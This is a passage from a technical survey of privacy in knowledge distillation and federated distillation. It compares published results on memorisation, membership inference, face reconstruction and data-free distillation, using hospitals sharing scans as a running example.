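Borkar and colleagues found a much more favourable result with language models. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters on a million web texts and distilled it into one with 1.4 billion, using the same texts. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the smaller model in the ordinary way. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the experiment with two other families of models:

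| Share of texts memorised | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Small model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Small model, distilled | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The Pythia teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the ordinary small model had not, and the student could reproduce only 18 of them. Of the 706 texts the student could reproduce, 676 were also memorised by both other models. These tended to be predictable texts that compress well, which a small model is likely to memorise with or without a teacher.

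The researchers attribute the difference to soft targets. Ordinary training pushes the small model to give the exact next token a high probability, even when it has no good way to predict that token, so it memorizes the passage. A distilled student that can't match its teacher's confidence can instead spread its probability over several tokens.

Training on text written by the teacher removes some of this protection. The student's overall rate was still 0.07%, but it reproduced 50 of the texts that only the teacher had memorised, more than 2.7 times as many as with soft targets. The researchers had prompted the teacher with the opening of each training text, so where it had memorised the rest, it reproduced the original passage and the student trained on that.

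Removing vulnerable texts before distillation can reduce how much the student memorises. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 memorised texts and distilled the same teacher again, the new student memorised only four. They could also predict which texts a student would memorise, based on how well each text compressed and how predictable it was to the teacher. Hospitals could screen radiology reports this way before distilling a model that writes them. However, Borkar and colleagues cite work by Dankers and Raunak (2025) on machine translation, in which students trained on the teacher's translations typically inherited what the teacher had memorised.

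### Why the two studies differ

One group measured recitation and the other measured membership inference. To recite a passage, a model has to get 50 tokens in a row exactly right, while membership inference needs only a small shift in the model's probabilities. A student could therefore recite nothing and still reveal who was in the data. Membership inference is the more relevant test for the hospitals, because a network that outputs three diagnoses can't reproduce a scan.

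Borkar's group mainly compared the student with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same texts, to see whether the student memorises less. Jagielski's group compared the student with the teacher, to see whether the student protects data it never saw. Both found that students leak less than teachers on average, but Jagielski's group also found that some of the most exposed individuals gained almost no protection.

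The difference in data only partly explains these results. When teacher and student trained on the same images, relying more on the teacher slightly helped the membership attack, while Borkar's group found that distillation on shared texts greatly reduced recitation. The two studies used different tests and different student models. The student model in Borkar's study had about an eighth of the teacher's parameters, which left it less room to memorise.

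Two studies found opposite effects of temperature on privacy. Jagielski's group found that lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate by a factor of about four. Borkar's group found that raising the temperature reduced memorisation. Both effects are plausible, because a higher temperature flattens the targets. Flatter targets pass on more of the teacher's small probabilities, which can hold traces of particular examples, but they also train the student less strongly to produce one exact token. A setting that makes a student less likely to reproduce its training data could therefore make membership easier to infer.

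### Comparing published teachers and students

In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) used three attacks to compare 12 teacher-student pairs of published language models. They found no consistent difference in the attacks' overall accuracy. The difference was statistically significant in 10 cases, and in seven of those the attack did worse against the teacher. They concluded that teachers protect their training data better than students do.

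The evidence for this is weak. Cui and colleagues' clearest example compares Llama 3.1 8B, as teacher, with Llama 3.2 3B, as student. The attack classified 16.3% of the test texts correctly only when aimed at the student, all of them members, and 14.4% correctly only when aimed at the teacher, all of them non-members. Every verdict that differed was therefore "non-member" for the teacher and "member" for the student, and nearly half of these extra "member" verdicts were false. They chose the cut-off between the two verdicts at random, and a different cut-off could have changed the balance.

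Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. One attack was right only 10.3% of the time against BERT, an older language model. The study counts this as good protection, but an attacker could reverse the answers and be right almost 90% of the time. For BERT and GPT-2, the non-members also came from a collection published in 2024, years after the models, so the attacks may have detected differences in subject or style.

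The attacks didn't use shadow models to adjust for how hard each text is. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that most attacks of this kind recognise non-members well but can't reliably tell an easy text that the model never saw from a difficult one that it did. Cui and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Jagannatha and colleagues, which used US hospital records and found that BERT leaked more than its student DistilBERT.

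### Testing a student before release

To find out what their own student reveals, hospitals would have to test it, and a good test takes a lot of computation. Jagielski's group usually used 100 shadow models. For the five hospitals, each shadow model would require repeating the whole federated training and distillation process with a random half of the scans left out. This is feasible for small classifiers but could take too much computation for three-dimensional segmentation.

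An outside attacker may have an easier job, because a large public collection of similar scans might be enough to train the shadow models. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack worked just as well when the shadow models learned from entirely separate data of the same kind. They also tested a version that needs less computation, in which all the shadow models are trained in advance and never on the scan being tested. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

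Removing duplicates reduces the risk for the patients concerned, but nobody can predict by how much. Training the teacher with differential privacy puts a provable limit on that risk, and the same limit applies to a student that learns about the scans only through that teacher.

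## Exchanging predictions on shared data

A hospital can also send the server only its network's predictions instead of the network itself. The hospitals' predictions are comparable only if they are for the same images, so most methods of this kind need a proxy set, a collection of inputs that everyone in the federation may see. Sharing predictions lets the hospitals use different network designs, and they usually send far less data.

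### One round of FedMD

Federated distillation is the general name for this kind of exchange. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, developed a version for hospitals and companies that want to design their own networks and may prefer not to reveal them. Each client first trains its network on a labelled public dataset and then on its private data. After that, each round has four steps:

1. Each client runs its network on a selection of public inputs and sends the logits to the server.
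2. The server averages the clients' logits for each input and sends the averages back.
3. Each client trains its network to match these averages on the public inputs.
4. Each client trains for a few more passes on its private data.

The average in step 2 is the consensus. For $m$ clients with networks $f_1$ to $f_m$, and a public input $x_i$, it is

$$\tilde f(x_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x_i)$$

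Suppose two hospitals run their networks on the same public scan. One network gives logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "clear", "benign" and "malignant", and the other gives 1, 3 and 0. The consensus is the average, 2.5, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. The clients together act as the teacher, and each client's network is also a student. At the end of the round, the server has a soft target for every public scan in the selection, so it could train a small network for the clinics without receiving any hospital's weights.

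Li and Wang tested this with ten clients, each with a different network. In one test, the public set was CIFAR-10 and the private images came from CIFAR-100. Each client had to recognise several broad groups, but had images of only one kind of thing from each group, 20 per kind. A client that had seen wolves but no lions, for example, had to classify lions as large carnivores, which it could learn only from the other clients. Across all the tests, exchanging predictions raised accuracy by an average of 20% compared with training alone, usually to within a few percent of the accuracy from pooled data. The clients had much to gain, because in some tests they had only three private images per class.

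### Sharpened averages and false predictions

Averaging flattens the targets when the clients disagree, as in the example above, where both networks were fairly confident but their average is not. This happens often when the clients' data are uneven. DS-FL, a method by Itahara and colleagues, therefore sharpens the averaged probabilities by applying another softmax with a temperature of 0.1. For the two hospitals, this turns averages of 0.53, 0.45 and 0.03 into 0.69, 0.31 and 0.005. Sharpening gives the clients a clearer target, but if most of them are wrong about an image, it puts even more probability on a wrong class. DS-FL also needs no labels for the public data.

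Cronus, another method from the same period, addresses clients that send false predictions, whether through malice or a fault. A single client can shift a plain average by any amount if it sends extreme enough numbers, so Cronus computes the consensus with a statistical estimate that a few extreme values can't move very far.

### FedDF: the server runs the clients' networks

In Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, the clients send weights, as in federated averaging, and the server does all the distillation. Their method, FedDF, starts by averaging the clients' weights. The server then treats the averaged network as a student and the separate client networks as a teacher. It runs them all on unlabelled images and trains the student to lower

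$$L = D_{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k f_k(x)\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(f_S(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the softmax, $f_S$ is the student and $K$ is the number of clients in that round. If the clients use several network designs, the server keeps one student per design and trains each on the average of all the clients' logits.

Distillation recovers some of the accuracy lost by averaging weights. Lin and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 20 clients and used CIFAR-100 images as the proxy set. The parameter α controls how uneven the split is. Every client has nearly the same mixture of classes when α is 10 or more, but most have images from only a few classes when α is 0.1. At α = 0.1, FedDF reached 71.4% accuracy after 100 rounds, compared with 68.4% for the better of two versions of federated averaging. Training on all the data in one place gave 86%.

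The larger benefit was speed. In one comparison at α = 0.1, federated averaging needed 325 rounds to reach 75% accuracy and FedDF needed 39. Each round generates the same traffic under both methods, so FedDF cut total traffic by a factor of about eight. But the server decided when to stop each round of distillation by testing the student on labelled images held out from CIFAR-10. An institute that copied the method would need some labelled scans of its own.

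### One average per class

A method that Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2018 needs no proxy set. Like FedDistill, it has clients exchange only their average outputs for each class and use the results as extra targets. For client $k$ with $n_{k,c}$ examples of class $c$, the average is

$$\bar f_k(c) = \frac{1}{n_{k,c}} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} f_k(x_i)$$

With ten classes, a client sends ten averages of ten numbers each, which take up only 400 bytes. However, accuracy is lower than with federated averaging, by roughly 15% on MNIST according to Lin and colleagues.

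The method also depends on clients having classes in common. If only one hospital has malignant scans, no other hospital can supply an average for "malignant", so that hospital gets back only its own.

### Proxy sets that don't match

The early experiments left open how much the choice of public images matters. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, give a direct comparison, although their main subject was privacy. Ten clients shared 40,000 images from CIFAR-10. The proxy set was either the remaining 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images or images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes:

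| Split and proxy set | Training alone | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even, CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Nearly even, CIFAR-100 | 53.2% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Very uneven, CIFAR-10 | 22.8% | 60.6% | 45.0% | 42.2% |
| Very uneven, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 49.9% | 43.6% | 43.4% |

Exchanging predictions helped in every case, even when the public images came from different classes than the ones the clients had to recognise. FedMD lost the most from this mismatch, almost 11 points on the very uneven split, while DS-FL and Cronus hardly changed. FedMD probably lost more because it also trains on the public labels. With CIFAR-10 as the proxy set, each client gets 10,000 correctly labelled images of the classes it has to recognise, which it could have used without any federation. The CIFAR-100 rows are therefore a better measure of what the exchange itself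 contributes.

Two comparisons from 2026 disagree about whether FedMD beats federated averaging on uneven data. Medjadji, Kubler and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Federated Knowledge Distillation with Distributed Neural Architecture Search*, present FedKD-NAS, in which each client chooses a network to suit its own hardware and the server blends the clients' average predictions with those of a teacher trained on public data. Li, Su and colleagues, in *FedCD*, have the server distil from both the features and the logits of the clients' networks. Both groups tested on CIFAR-10, Medjadji's with MobileNetV2 and Li's with ResNet-18:

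| Method | Medjadji, even | Medjadji, very uneven | Li, nearly even | Li, very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 77.0% | 51.3% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| FedMD | 71.9% | 58.6% | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| FedDF | 49.9% | 44.4% | 95.9% | 86.5% |
| The group's own method | 69.2% | 66.7% | 95.9% | 89.2% |

Medjadji's figures for FedDF are hard to believe. FedDF starts each round from the averaged weights, which on their own gave 77.0% on the even split, so the distillation step must have made a good network much worse. Lin's and Li's groups both found that this step improves the network. For FedMD, the choice of public images may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100, whereas Medjadji and colleagues describe their public images as coming from the same domain as the private ones or a related one. When the public images are a poor match, predictions about them carry much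 less information than weights do. Federated averaging avoids this problem because it needs no public images.

### When a client has never seen the class

A network trained only on malignant scans will call every scan malignant, including the healthy ones in the proxy set, so averaging such predictions gives worthless targets. *Federated Distillation on Edge Devices* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2025) tested this extreme case with ten clients that had no classes in common. In its method, EdgeFD, each client sends predictions only for public images that resemble its private ones. The client summarises its private data as one or more central points and ignores any public image that lies too far from them. Selective-FD, an earlier method, uses a slower filter for the same purpose and adds a second filter on the server.

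| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-class averages (two methods) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| DS-FL | 35.3% | 36.0% | 12.1% |
| FedMD | 88.7% | 64.6% | 15.8% |
| Selective-FD | 94.7% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| EdgeFD | 98.9% | 88.6% | 82.6% |

Guessing gives 10%, so the methods with per-class averages learned nothing from the exchange. Mujtaba and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from earlier reports, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but the difference between filtering and not filtering on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be explained by the set-up. With an even split, filtering made almost no difference, and clients that trained alone on CIFAR-10 reached 85.5%, within 1.5 percentage points of every method.

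These results required a large loss of privacy, because the proxy set consisted of the clients' own data. Each client gave the server 10% to 20% of its private images, which the server then distributed to all the clients. The five hospitals would have to share 1,000 to 2,000 of their 10,000 scans. Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge the threat and suggest using synthetic images instead, but they didn't test any.

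Another approach is to give more weight to some clients than to others. Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data*, set the weights by each client's training loss $\ell_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\beta \ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta \ell_j}}$$

With $\beta = 5$, the value used in their experiments, a client with a loss of 0.2 counts about four and a half times as much as one with a loss of 0.5. They tested this on Amazon reviews, with five clients that each held a different product category. The central model had to judge whether a review was positive, and was measured by F1 score, which combines the rates of missed and false detections. It scored 79.1% with equal weights and 82.0% with loss-based weights. Training on pooled data gave 86.4%.

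Most of the gain came from clothing, the largest category, which rose from 80.5% to 89.3%. Health products fell from 77.1% to 74.7%. A client can have a low training loss because its model is good, but also because its data are easy or the model has memorised them. A hospital with difficult cases would have a high loss and therefore little influence, even if no other client had seen such cases.

### How much traffic predictions save

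For $M$ public images and $C$ classes, at four bytes per number, a client's predictions take up $4MC$ bytes. FedMD used 5,000 public images per round. With ten classes, that makes

$$4 \times 5{,}000 \times 10 = 200{,}000 \text{ bytes} = 0.2 \text{ MB}$$

ResNet-18's weights, about 11.2 million of them, take up 45 MB, more than 200 times as much. The hospitals have only three classes, so their predictions would fit into 60 KB. Each client also receives the consensus, which is the same size as its own predictions.

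How much traffic is saved by sending predictions instead of weights depends on the size of the network and the number of classes. Medjadji and colleagues report a 44-fold saving on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, whose weights take up 8.9 MB. With LeNet-5, a very small network, and handwritten characters in 47 classes, predictions took about 1.9 times as much traffic as weights. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, predictions for 5,000 images would take up 20 MB.

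These figures exclude the public images, which every client has to download once. Five thousand CIFAR images take up only 15 MB uncompressed, but 5,000 chest X-rays of 1 MB each would take up 5 GB, as much as sending ResNet-18 about 110 times. Exchanging predictions reduces total traffic only if the clients already have the images or the training lasts for many rounds.

For segmentation, the advantage disappears altogether, because the network makes a separate prediction for every pixel. One map of 512 by 512 pixels with 19 classes takes up

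$$4 \times 512 \times 512 \times 19 \approx 20 \text{ MB}$$

Three such maps take up more space than all of ResNet-18's weights, and 5,000 would need about 100 GB. A single CT scan with 100 slices of that size and 14 classes would need 1.5 GB.

Clients could send only the most likely class for each pixel, which takes one byte per pixel and cuts each map to 0.26 MB. Maps for 100 images would then be smaller than the weights, even before compression. But the student would learn from very few images, and without the other classes' probabilities. Hospitals that want a shared segmentation network will usually send less data by exchanging weights than by exchanging predictions.

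### Inferring a hospital's mix of diagnoses

Shi and colleagues showed how much a server can infer about clients' private images from their networks' predictions on public images. Many researchers have treated these predictions as safe to share because they don't describe any private image, but the networks that make them were trained on private images. The server in the study is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. It receives neither weights nor gradients, but it chooses which public images the clients run through their networks, as in the methods Shi and colleagues tested.

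A client's predictions can reveal the rough proportion of each class in its data. Networks tend to assign higher probabilities to classes that were common in their training data. Shi and colleagues trained a network on a set with too many cats and trucks, then tested it on images of horses. The average probability was 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". If the public images cover all classes equally, the client's average probabilities across those images therefore give a rough estimate of its own class proportions. For example, a hospital whose network gives "malignant" an average probability of 0.5 on a balanced set probably trained it on a large share of malignant scans.

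They tested this on FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus with ten clients. For the very uneven split of CIFAR-10, the largest error for any class averaged 14 to 18 percentage points, compared with 57 for random guesses. For the nearly even split, it was 2 to 4 points, compared with 13. Even inaccurate estimates generally ranked the classes correctly. FedMD leaked slightly less than the others because its clients had first trained on the labelled public images, but most of this advantage disappeared when those images came from CIFAR-100.

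Class proportions can be confidential even though they don't identify any patient, for example if they reveal that a hospital has an outbreak or that a company's customers have stopped paying.

### Inferring who was in the data

The same server can also attempt membership inference on an image it already has. It hides the image among the public ones, and the client's network makes a prediction for it as usual. The server then checks whether the network is more confident than expected for an image outside its training data.

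To tell whether a client's network trained on an image, the server must estimate how confident the network would be if it hadn't. The likelihood-ratio attack estimates this with shadow models trained on similar data, which the server doesn't have. Shi and colleagues found two substitutes. If the clients have similar class proportions, the server can compare the target client's prediction for an image with the other clients' predictions for it. Otherwise, the server can distil students from the target client's predictions on the remaining public images. These students behave much like the client's network in general, but they tend to be less confident about the private images because they have never trained on them.

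The table shows the share of members that the second version identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. A random guess would identify 1%:

| Private data and split | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearly even | 20.9% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10, nearly even, CIFAR-100 as proxy set | 11.2% | 34.6% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 9.7% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, nearly even | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

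The version that used the other clients for comparison identified 20% to 22% on the nearly even split of CIFAR-10, whichever of the three methods the clients used.

The attack is less effective when the data is split very unevenly. A client's network is then overconfident about its most common classes whether or not it has seen the image, so its confidence is a poorer sign of membership. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the attack was barely better than guessing, probably because networks overfit such simple images less. Training less on private data also weakens the attack. In a separate test with DS-FL, it identified 15.4% of members when clients made six passes over their private data per round, and 8.1% when they made two. The version with distilled students also became less successful over the first rounds, because learning from each other reduced the clients' overfitting,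 and then levelled off.

### Reconstructing faces

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) went further in *Breaching FedMD* and reconstructed images of people's faces. In their experiments, each class is a person, and a client's network learns to recognise the people in its private photographs. Whoever runs the server tries to find out what those people look like.

The attack uses the difference in confidence between a client's network and the server's. A client's network that has trained on clear photographs of someone identifies that person with near-total confidence, while the server's network, trained only on public data, does so with lower confidence. The attacker trains a third network to reconstruct an image from the two networks' predictions, using public photographs, for which it has both the predictions and the image. The attacker then gives this third network the pair of predictions it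 would expect from a private photograph, with high confidence from the client and lower confidence from the server, and the network outputs a face.

The attack works only if the public set contains altered photographs of the same people. In these experiments, the photographs showed them wearing masks, at a younger age or out of focus. The attack therefore recovers what the alteration hid, and does not reconstruct the face of someone absent from the public set.

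Takahashi and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if it resembled the average private photograph of the right person more than that of any other private person, or any average public image. With 200 people to reconstruct, the success rates were:

| Public photographs of the targets | FedMD, 1 client | FedMD, 10 clients | DS-FL, 1 client | DS-FL, 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 94.0% | 74.5% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
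| Younger | 60.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% | 15.0% |
| Masked | 99.5% | 79.0% | 99.5% | 15.5% |

Some of this success could come from the public photographs alone, since the attacker also used software to sharpen them, age them or remove the masks, and steered the reconstruction towards the edited photographs. Removing the masks produced faces very close to the private ones before the attack used any predictions. But without the edited photographs, the attack on FedMD with ten clients still succeeded for 66% to 77% of people, so the predictions themselves contained a lot of information.

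DS-FL's figures with ten clients are lower partly because it uses no public labels, so the attacker couldn't prepare a separate estimate for each person. The attack also succeeded less often when the public set was smaller and there were more people to reconstruct. The largest drop was with the younger photographs, from 63.5% to 47.4%.

The attack always produces a typical image for the class, not an exact copy of any private photograph. The hospitals' classes are diagnoses instead of people, so the same attack would at best produce a typical malignant scan, which reveals little about any patient unless only one patient has that diagnosis.

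Sending updates is even riskier than sending predictions. Takahashi and colleagues attacked federated averaging with ten clients and reconstructed 85.5% to 98.5% of people from gradients. The attack used no public photographs of them but required knowing how many people were in each client's data. Without the altered photographs, the attack on predictions did worse than the attack on gradients on all three datasets.

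### Adding the predictions without seeing them

Both attacks need each client's separate predictions, but FedMD's consensus needs only their sum. Secure aggregation can therefore hide the parts, just as it does for weights. It is also cheaper than for weights, since a hospital has to mask 15,000 numbers instead of 11.2 million. Whether other methods can work this way depends on what the server does with the predictions:

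| Method | What the server needs | Is a sum enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FedMD | Average logits | Yes |
| DS-FL | Average probabilities, which it then sharpens | Yes |
| Per-class averages | Total output and number of clients for each class | Yes, with two sums |
| Loss-based weights | Weighted logits and total weight | Yes, with two sums |
| EdgeFD | Predictions from clients that know the image | Only if several clients know it |
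| Cronus | Separate predictions, to find the extreme ones | No |
| FedDF | Separate networks, to run them | No |

Adaptive weights are harder than a plain average because each client's weight depends on every other client's loss. Xiao and Liu's formula allows a way round this. Each client can multiply its logits by its own $e^{-\beta \ell_k}$ and send the result, along with the factor itself, both under masks. The server adds up each and divides one total by the other:

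$$\hat z = \frac{\sum_k e^{-\beta \ell_k}\, z_k}{\sum_k e^{-\beta \ell_k}}$$

This gives the same answer as before, but nobody could detect a client that reported a false loss to gain influence. It also doesn't work for another version of the method, in which a language model sets the weights from all the clients' losses, scores and predictions.

Filtering causes a different problem for secure aggregation. EdgeFD's clients could send zeros for images they don't know and a separate masked count of those they do. But if only one hospital has ever seen a certain growth, it will be the only one to send a prediction for the public scans that show it, so the sum will be that hospital's prediction. Secure aggregation therefore gives the least protection when only one client knows an image, which is also when filtering is most useful.

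FedDF can't use secure aggregation as long as the server runs each client's network. The clients could instead run their own networks on the public images and send masked logits, since FedDF's loss uses only their average. The server could get the averaged weights from a second masked sum. Lin and colleagues mention exchanging locally computed logits as a possible extension, but didn't test it. The clients would have to do more computation. They would also all need the same network design, or each group of clients sharing a design would have to be large enough for a sum to hide each member's weights.

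Even a server that receives only the sum of the hospitals' predictions could estimate the class proportions of the whole federation, and perhaps whether a scan was in some hospital's data, though not which hospital's. With five hospitals, each network contributes a fifth of the average, so one network's unusual confidence may still be noticeable. Neither Shi's group nor Takahashi's tested a server that received only sums, so the remaining risk is unknown.

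### Sending less

Clients can also make their predictions less informative. Cronus's clients send probabilities instead of logits, and Shi and colleagues attribute the membership attack's slightly worse performance against Cronus than against DS-FL to this difference. A small effect isn't surprising, because probabilities contain almost as much information as logits. Rounding the probabilities or sending only the most likely class would remove more information, but it would also remove much of what makes soft targets useful. A count of the most likely classes would still give some indication of a hospital's class proportions.

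Using fewer public images makes the attack only slightly less successful. With DS-FL on CIFAR-10, it identified 32.0% of members when clients made predictions for 10,000 images per round and 29.3% with 5,000. Running fewer rounds doesn't prevent these attacks either, because they already work in the first round.

A client can withhold its predictions for public images that are also in its training data. Shi and colleagues countered this by estimating the missing prediction from the client's other predictions, or from its predictions for slightly altered copies of the image. The attack then identified only 4.2% to 4.5% of members, down from about 22%, but that is still over four times the rate from guessing. The client would also have to withhold some other predictions at random, or the gaps would reveal which images it had trained on.

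The hospitals could agree on the public images before training starts and check that nobody changes them. This would remove the server's best opportunity for an attack, because it could no longer add a patient's scan, or altered copies of it, and would have to rely on any similar images already in the set. Adding noise to the predictions is the other common defence, and the only one here that can provide a mathematical guarantee.

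## Synthetic inputs in place of real data

For a rare growth, there may be no public scans similar enough to the private ones to serve as a proxy set. The server can then try data-free distillation, in which it synthesises images from the teacher, without any real examples, and trains the student on the teacher's outputs for them. It makes each image by adjusting the pixels while keeping the teacher's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to fit a fixed set of images.

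### Deep inversion

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced DeepInversion, on which many later methods build. It starts with an image of random noise $\hat x$ and a class $y$ chosen in advance, then changes the pixels step by step to lower

$$L(\hat x) = H\big(y,\,p(\hat x)\big) + \alpha_{1} R_{\text{smooth}}(\hat x) + \alpha_{2} R_{\text{size}}(\hat x) + \alpha_{3} R_{\text{feature}}(\hat x)$$

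The first term is the cross-entropy between the chosen class and the teacher's probabilities $p(\hat x)$. If the chosen class is "cat", this term pushes the image towards one that the teacher classifies as a cat. This is not enough, because the teacher can give "cat" a probability close to 1 for an image that still looks like noise. The next two terms penalise sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels and very large pixel values, which makes the image smoother but not much more like a photograph.

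The last term uses information that many convolutional networks store about their training data. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel by its mean and variance over the current batch of images. During training, each layer also keeps a running average of these means and variances, which the network needs later for classifying single images. DeepInversion compares the stored values with those of a batch of synthetic images:

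$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \big\|\mu_l(\hat x) - \mu_l^{\text{stored}}\big\| + \sum_l \big\|\sigma_l^2(\hat x) - (\sigma_l^{2})^{\text{stored}}\big\|$$

Suppose a layer has one channel, with a stored mean of 0.8 and a stored variance of 0.25. If a synthetic batch has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.09, the layer adds 0.60 + 0.16 = 0.76 to the loss. Lowering this term makes the synthetic images activate the teacher's filters about as strongly and with about as much variation as the real images did.

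Synthetic images can still be too similar to each other. A second version, Adaptive DeepInversion, therefore adds a term that rewards images on which the teacher and the partly trained student disagree:

$$R_{\text{compete}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(D_{KL}(p^t\,\|\,m) + D_{KL}(p^s\,\|\,m)\Big), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^t + p^s)$$

If the networks agree exactly, this equals 1. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9, it falls to 0.63. Yin and colleagues made a new batch of such images after every 50 steps of distillation. The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 students as they added each term:

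| Terms in the loss | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| Smoothness and pixel size added | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| Stored statistics added | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| Disagreement added | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| Teacher | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The stored statistics account for most of the gain. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the images as dream-like textures that are still good enough to teach a student. Making them takes a lot of computation, since Yin and colleagues needed 2,000 updates for each batch of 256 small images, but a developer can reuse the finished set for several students.

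### Training a generator

A developer can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, instead of optimising each image separately. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods. An early one, DAFL, rewards the generator for images that the teacher classifies confidently, that strongly activate the teacher's last features, and that are spread evenly over the classes. In Yin's comparison, a student trained with DAFL reached 92.22% on the ResNet pair, between the results for the two versions of DeepInversion.

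Other methods set the generator $G$ against the student $S$. With teacher $T$, random numbers $z$ and a measure of disagreement $D$, the goal is

$$\min_S\,\max_G\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[D\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between two steps. The generator learns to make images on which the student's output differs from the teacher's, and the student then learns to match the teacher on those images. The student would learn nothing from images on which the two networks already agree. But disagreement alone doesn't make an image resemble the teacher's training data, so many methods also train the generator to match the stored statistics or to make images that the teacher assigns to a chosen class.

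### Using only the teacher's outputs

DeepInversion needs the teacher's weights to compute how each pixel affects the loss. Black-box methods work without them. ZOPGA-KD estimates the effect by making small random changes to an image and recording how the teacher's output responds. If $J(x)$ is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the chosen class, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{s_1 r_1 + \dots + s_n r_n}{n}, \qquad s_k = \frac{J(x+\epsilon r_k) - J(x)}{\epsilon}$$

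Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are random patterns, $\epsilon$ is a small number, and $s_k$ is the slope of $J$ in the direction of pattern $r_k$. If adding 0.01 times a pattern raises $J$ from −2.000 to −1.997, the slope in that direction is 0.3, and the pattern gets a weight of 0.3 in the average. A pattern that lowers the probability gets a negative weight. ZOPGA-KD averages eight patterns, moves the image a short way in the resulting direction, and repeats this until the teacher gives the chosen class a probability of 99.9% or the image has been moved 2,000 times. The student then learns to match the teacher's logits on randomly altered versions of the finished images.

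| Dataset and student | Distilled on real images | ZOPGA-KD | Queries to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small LeNet-5 | 99.00% | 97.40% | 347 million |
| Fashion-MNIST, small LeNet-5 | 88.47% | 80.06% | 764 million |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | 82.85% | 78.41% | 200 million |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.28% | 87.97% | 44 million |

Training the ResNet student on 200,000 synthetic images instead of 40,000 raised its accuracy to 91.32%, but generating the images alone took 161 million queries. These scores are slightly too high because Mukherjee and colleagues tested the student on real images after every pass through the data and reported the best result. A server without real scans couldn't use such tests to decide when to stop training.

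The hospitals' server has the shared network's weights, so it doesn't need a black-box method. The results matter to a hospital that keeps its own network behind an interface, because someone could copy the network using only the probabilities it outputs. But the hospital would easily notice tens of millions of queries, and it could limit how many it answers.

### Large images, many classes and newer networks

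Harder tasks need more synthetic images. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports good results on digits with 10,000 images, but students on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, were still improving at around 100,000.

The teacher's design matters even more. Vision transformers and some recent convolutional networks use layer normalisation, which rescales each image separately and stores no averages, so DeepInversion's most useful term has nothing to match. He, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Statistical Priors*, measured the consequences. The table includes two earlier methods and their own, UniDFKD. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes of full-sized photographs, and the students in the "real images" column learned from labels without a teacher:

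| Dataset and type of network | Real images | DeepInversion | NAYER | UniDFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 95.20% | 89.69% | 95.21% | 95.33% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 94.01% | 53.34% | 85.86% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 73.80% | 14.51% | 57.51% | 70.41% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet | 84.72% | 55.98% | 78.60% | 83.08% |
| ImageNet-100, transformer | 83.20% | 3.60% | 39.30% | 71.16% |

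On small images with a ResNet teacher, synthetic inputs work about as well as real ones. But on ImageNet-100 with a transformer, DeepInversion does little better than guessing, and even the best method scores 12 points lower than training on real images.

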